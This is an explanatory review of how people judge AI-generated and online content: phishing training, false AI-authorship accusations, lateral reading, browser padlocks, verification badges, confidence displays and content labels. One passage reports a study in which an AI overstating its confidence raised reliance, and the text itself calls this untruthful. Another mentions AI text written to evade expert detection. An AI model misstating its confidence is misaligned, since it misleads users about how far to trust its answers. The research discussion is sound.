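Most employees who reached a lesson ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who had completed an interactive lesson, which asked questions about a sample email, had 19% lower odds of clicking later than others in the interactive groups. For text-only lessons, each completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later.

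These differences may partly arise because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson. Ho and colleagues argue that if this were the explanation, people who completed a page of text should also have done better, and they didn't. But finishing the interactive version required answering every question, so the people who finished it may have been more careful than those who finished the text.

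The employees also had to take a security course every year, but how recently they had taken it made no clear difference to whether they clicked. Earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes vanished after four or five months, and in one case after a month.

The benefit that training does have may come partly from reminding people that an email might be fake. People often don't think of that possibility unprompted, as Zhu and Molnar found with AI-written messages. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which emails warning of consequences for future failures worked as well as training.

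### Will every taught cue be copied?

People who make fake portraits can read the same advice as the people trying to detect them. Dawel points out that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. The researchers hope that overall impressions will stay useful as cues for longer, because they reflect how generators work. A generator learns from many faces and tends to produce average ones.

However, a fraudster can get around this without a better generator by producing a hundred faces and choosing the quirkiest. Jakesch and colleagues showed that this kind of selection works for text when they picked out AI-written profiles that readers would find especially human.

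Training can still be worthwhile if copying is slow or incomplete. For example, most of Russell and colleagues' experts could still detect articles that an AI had written to evade their guidebook. A 20-minute course may be worthwhile even if its cues work for only a year, as long as someone keeps testing them and withdraws the ones that fail.

Practice is easier to keep up to date than a list of cues, because the trainer needs only fresh examples with known sources and doesn't have to work out which cues are valid. If a new model leaves no usable cues, people can at least learn from practice that they are guessing, which they can't learn from a list.

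### False accusations

A reader who learns cues and then accuses someone of using AI can do serious harm, especially in schools. Suppose a teacher receives 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI. Even with the improved discrimination in the first table (60% hits and 30% false alarms), the teacher will flag 12 AI essays and 24 human ones, so two thirds of the accusations will be false.

Now suppose newer models stop using the features on the teacher's list, and the hit rate falls to 20%. If students write as before, the teacher will flag 4 AI essays and the same 24 human ones, so 86% of the accusations will be false. The teacher may not notice, because the number of flagged essays will be nearly the same as before, and students who deny using AI could be lying.

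Readers like Russell and colleagues' experts would do much better. With 93% hits and 3% false alarms, only about one accusation in nine would be wrong. But those experts were a small, selected group, and a teacher who has read a list of AI words has no reason to assume similar skill. Feeling sure doesn't prevent mistakes either, since Milička and colleagues' untrained participants did badly when they were most confident. Milička and colleagues also cite a study in which both new and experienced teachers were overconfident about detecting AI essays.

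Accusations can damage professional writers too. As Dibia notes about book reviews, suspicion of AI authorship affects sales and attaches to named authors whether or not it is accurate.

### Checking instead of judging by appearance

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to see what others say about its source. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the technique after watching 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and trusted features such as an official-looking logo or domain name. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look up the organization behind the site, and they reached better-supported conclusions much faster.

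People can learn to use new cues. In a 2022 study by Wineburg and colleagues, high-school teachers taught six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading. The 271 students in their classes improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes.

A brief prompt has a weaker effect. Also in 2022, Folco Panizza and colleagues tested a pop-up with fact-checking advice in two online experiments, in which 5,387 people judged whether posts about science were valid. The pop-up led more people to check, but it improved accuracy only when people didn't know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy more generally, so lack of effort seems to be part of the problem, as it was in the hospital trial.

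When a new AI model appears, training in lateral reading is more useful than a list of surface cues because a fraudster can use AI to polish a website in minutes but can less easily change what established newspapers and professional bodies have written about the organization behind it. Lateral reading also helps people judge whether a source is reliable, which is often more useful to know than whether an AI wrote the text.

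Searching online to check a claim can fail when the search returns poor information. In five experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in 2024, people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. People therefore need to judge the search results as well. Several websites that repeat a claim add little evidence if they all copied it from the same source.

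## Designing interfaces that supply valid cues and feedback

Designers of AI products can change the cues instead of training users to read them. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call a cue to a system's trustworthiness "warranted" if the designer uses it truthfully, it reflects a real property of the system, and it leads users to calibrated trust. Designers can test the last condition by changing the property and seeing whether users' trust changes too. If people trust a chatbot as much at 60% accuracy as at 90%, its accuracy display has failed, even if the figure it shows is correct.

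A warranted cue can still lose validity when dishonest companies copy it. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as audit records or certification by an established review board. They admit that this could disadvantage small companies.

Spence's condition is that a cue must cost more for those who lack the quality it signals. Liao and Sundar count a user-friendly visual explanation as more expensive than an accuracy figure, but that explanation may cost as much to build for a bad system as for a good one. A certificate is better evidence if bad systems fail the test required to get it.

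### The browser padlock

For almost 30 years, web browsers showed a padlock next to the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the data sent between the browser and the site. The padlock never meant that the site's owner was honest, but few scammers used HTTPS while it was rare. Mimecast's *Encryption Is No Longer the Hallmark of A Secure Webpage* reports that 10% of phishing attacks led to HTTPS sites in early 2017. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) reports that 83% did in the first quarter of 2021. Nearly all of those sites had the weakest kind of certificate, which is often free and shows only that the holder controls the web address.

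Suppose the share of honest sites with a padlock rose from 50% to 95% over the same period. A padlock would have gone from being five times as common on honest sites as on phishing sites (50% against 10%) to only 1.14 times as common (95% against 83%). A missing padlock would have become a stronger warning, going from 1.8 times as common on phishing sites as on honest ones (90% against 50%) to 3.4 times as common (17% against 5%). Once nearly everyone has a mark of quality, it makes more sense to flag those without it than those with it.

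Few users knew exactly what the browser's padlock icon meant. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Only 11% thought the icon meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% thought it meant a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% thought it meant only other things, such as protection from phishing.

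The researchers also showed everyone the same unfamiliar online shop, with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon in the address bar. The table shows how many people said they would probably continue with an order. The figure for "everyone else" with the neutral icon is calculated from the other figures.

| Icon | All respondents | Those who mentioned the padlock or its absence | Everyone else |
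|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Neutral icon | 53% | 21% | 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 61% |

When the padlock was missing, about a quarter of respondents mentioned it, and people who mentioned it accounted for the whole difference between the versions. Some may have cited it to justify a decision they had made for other reasons. Still, removing a familiar cue can evidently make people suspicious of an honest site.

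This problem should be temporary if the cue disappears everywhere at once, because users then see many good sites without it. Google announced the change in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). Helme (2023) reports in *It's been a really long time coming, but, the end is finally* that the neutral icon was due on desktop computers from about September 2023 and later on Android, while iPhones would show no icon. Google said it chose the new icon because it does not imply trustworthiness and is more obviously clickable. In the survey, however, 40% clicked the neutral icon to learn more about the shop's security, compared with 50% for the padlock.

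### A costly cue that nobody used

Browsers also had a cue that was harder to fake. If a company paid for an "extended validation" certificate and passed identity checks that took days or weeks, browsers showed its legal name beside the web address. APWG's report mentions only 11 phishing sites with such certificates, all of them legitimate sites that criminals had hacked.

In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the company name from a random 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of people in each group. Hiding the name made no difference to most of the behaviour they measured, such as submitting forms or letting Chrome fill in credit card details. Because the sites were genuine, the experiment simulated a perfect imitation of a company's site without its certificate. Most people would apparently not have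 noticed that the name was missing.

The company name may have been a valid cue only because people ignored it. Researchers had shown that an attacker could get a certificate for a misleading company name, but scammers had little reason to do so if victims didn't look for a company name. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings, such as a full-page alert, rather than reassuring icons.

### The verification badge

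Twitter introduced its blue badge in 2009 to distinguish well-known people from impostors, and required proof of identity. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the same badge for $8 a month without checking identity. An account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly bought one and announced that insulin was free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove it.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Account Verification on Social Media*, surveyed 299 Americans in January 2023. Of these, 57% knew that the badge required payment, and 52% thought it required proof of identity. The share who believed both could be as low as about 9% of respondents, so the figures don't show that most people who knew about the payment also believed in the identity check.

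Old and new badges also looked identical in people's feeds until April 2023, so people couldn't tell the strong cue from the weak one there. The badge became even less reliable because of who bought it. Xiao and colleagues tracked 2.85 million accounts and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a badge.

Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024) ran a similar survey of 1,600 Americans later in 2023, reported in *I can say I'm John Travolta . . . but I'm not John Travolta*. Asked to describe Twitter's verification in their own words, 25% said it confirmed identity. Part of the drop from 52% comes from the change in format, because people mention fewer things unprompted than they tick on a list. In Xiao and colleagues' survey, 87% ticked identity checks as a general requirement for verification, but only 61% mentioned them when asked what a badge meant.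 The same proportional drop on the Twitter question would reduce 52% to about 36%, so the further drop to 25% probably reflects learning.

Facebook started selling badges in February 2023, with less publicity than Twitter, but kept its identity check. Only 10% of those asked about Facebook mentioned payment. Twitter users may therefore have learned what the badge now meant more from news coverage than from the badge itself.

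Knowing the rules also did little to change how people used the badge. Before asking about verification, Powers and colleagues showed participants two contradictory posts, one from an account with a badge. Whether the posts appeared to come from Twitter or Facebook, 44% of participants found the badge holder more credible. People gave badges that required official identification more weight only after reading a description of a verification policy.

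In December 2025, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for the badge's deceptive design. UKE, Poland's communications regulator, explains in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the law does not require platforms to verify users. The Commission objected that the badge misled them. According to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), X now calls badge holders "premium" instead of "verified" and is appealing against the fine.

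But as Samyn and Rossetti (2026) point out in *Renting credibility*, the badge looks the same as before. People who learned to trust it will keep giving it the same weight. Google avoided this problem by replacing the padlock with a different icon. A company that wants to sell subscriptions, or to change what a mark on its AI's answers means, should likewise use a new symbol.

### Showing where an AI is unsure

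Users have little idea which fluent answers to check, and a display of the AI's confidence could help them decide. In the first section's example of an AI that is right 90% of the time, 14 out of 100 answers are hedged, and 5 of those are wrong. A user who checks those 14 finds half of all the errors, whereas checking 14 answers at random would find one or two. But a user who rejects all 14 without checking discards nine right answers along with the five wrong ones.

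Experiments have had mixed results. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions. One reason is that people need knowledge the AI lacks to correct its mistakes. In a 2022 study by Barbosa and colleagues, showing probabilities for animal photos did not significantly improve people's calibration, and in some cases made them more sceptical.

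The same year, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people made better decisions when an AI overstated its confidence, because they followed its advice more. Overstating confidence violates Liao and Sundar's truthfulness condition, and it could also stop working once users learned to discount the stated confidence.

Verbal hedges can help too. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and were right more often. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

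A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In a 2023 experiment by Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues, people used an AI search tool to compare products. Colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information made them much more likely to spot errors and improved their decisions.

However, the highlighting has to mark the right passages. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2023, tested two versions with 30 programmers. Highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to edit made them faster, but highlighting the code that the model had given a low probability did not help. A model may give a variable name a low probability because many other names would work equally well. In that case, the highlighting shows that there were many alternatives, not whether the code is wrong, so it doesn't meet Liao and Sundar's relevance condition.

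Users who check only the highlighted passages get selective feedback. An interface could reduce this problem by occasionally asking them to check a random unhighlighted passage.

### Making answers cheap to check

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose 5% of an AI's claims are wrong and a check takes three minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if a mistake would waste more than an hour. If the interface shows the relevant source sentence beside each claim, and the check takes 15 seconds, it saves time on average whenever a mistake would waste more than five minutes.

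Making answers easier to check also gives people more outcomes to learn from. In the earlier example, someone who checked one answer in four instead of one in twenty would unlearn the useless cue after about 88 answers instead of 440.

In five studies published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. People were less likely to accept wrong answers when explanations made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers from a language model, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources.

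A link alone may not be enough, because most participants in Ding and colleagues' study never looked at the web addresses behind the citations. Showing the source text would remove a step, but the software has to copy it directly from the page. If the AI writes the quotation, the user is checking one AI-generated text against another. Even a real quotation can mislead without its context, so users still need the link.

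### Records of past accuracy

Most people see too few outcomes to estimate how reliable an AI is at each kind of task. If it is right 80% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 20 answers has a standard error of 9 percentage points. A company that pools 400 results can reduce this to 2 points and give separate figures for tasks such as summarizing contracts and answering legal questions.

Users seem to pay attention to such figures. In a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin that Nizri and colleagues summarize, a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected trust more than its confidence in each prediction did. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a military aid for telling friend from foe, in which people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more. However, greater reliance is an improvement only if the aid is reliable enough to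 justify it.

Liao and Sundar suggest showing performance figures when people first start using a system, because first impressions tend to anchor later judgments. The figures must come from tasks like the user's own. User ratings may be biased because people can't always recognize a wrong answer, and a company can choose tests its product does well on. An independent tester would make the figures harder to fake, but someone has to pay for the tests and repeat them after every major update.

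### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can ask users for their own answer before showing the AI's. Otherwise, they may read the AI's answer and feel that they would have reached it themselves. Answering first also lets users who later learn the right answers find out when they do better than the AI. If the AI doesn't see the user's answer, agreement between the two answers stays informative.

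In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

This design adds time to every question, including the many that the AI gets right. It may also lead people to cling to a wrong first answer. Liao and Sundar point out that people tend to treat an AI's agreement with them as evidence of its ability, which is reasonable for experts but not for novices. The design therefore suits a doctor reading a scan better than a tenant asking about an unfamiliar law.

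### Notices of what an update changed

An update notice tells users when to reconsider what they have learned about an AI. Even a notice without details can help them detect a decline sooner, because they already suspect a change.

Details about what changed could save users more work. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same test questions and list the kinds of question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A user's old rule does the most harm on these questions, as in Bansal and colleagues' game. A notice that the new version is "smarter" might encourage people to trust it on those same questions.

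There is little evidence on notices beyond the finding that they can help repair trust. A notice after every minor change would lead users to recheck answers that are as good as before, and they might stop reading the notices. Developers could reserve prominent notices for updates that change where many errors occur, and give the new version a visibly different name.

### Labels for AI-generated material

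A provenance label describes where a text or image came from. It helps readers judge authorship, but an "AI-generated" label doesn't show whether the content is true. In a 2024 paper reporting experiments with 4,976 people, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that this label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. People therefore wrongly rejected some true headlines, although the label's effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

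Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled material. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. This "implied truth effect" disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because people no longer took the absence of a warning to mean that someone had checked the headline. The warnings were about accuracy, not AI authorship, so AI labels may have a weaker effect, or none.

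If honest makers label their AI-generated images and deceivers don't, readers have reason to think an unlabelled image is more likely to be a real photograph, but also more likely to be deceptive. Suppose half of 100 images are AI-generated, and 10 of those are meant to deceive. The makers of the other 40 label them, which leaves 60 unlabelled images. The 10 deceptive images are the only AI-generated ones among them. The AI-generated share is therefore 17% of the unlabelled images, down from 50% of the whole set, while the deceptive share is also 17%, up from 10%.

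The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. On that timetable, both duties now apply.

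Machine-readable marks help readers only if the websites and apps they use detect and display the marks. People who want to deceive can use a generator that doesn't add marks, or try to remove them. Users will therefore see both marked and unmarked AI content, so an interface that labels content when it finds a mark should not present everything else as human-made.
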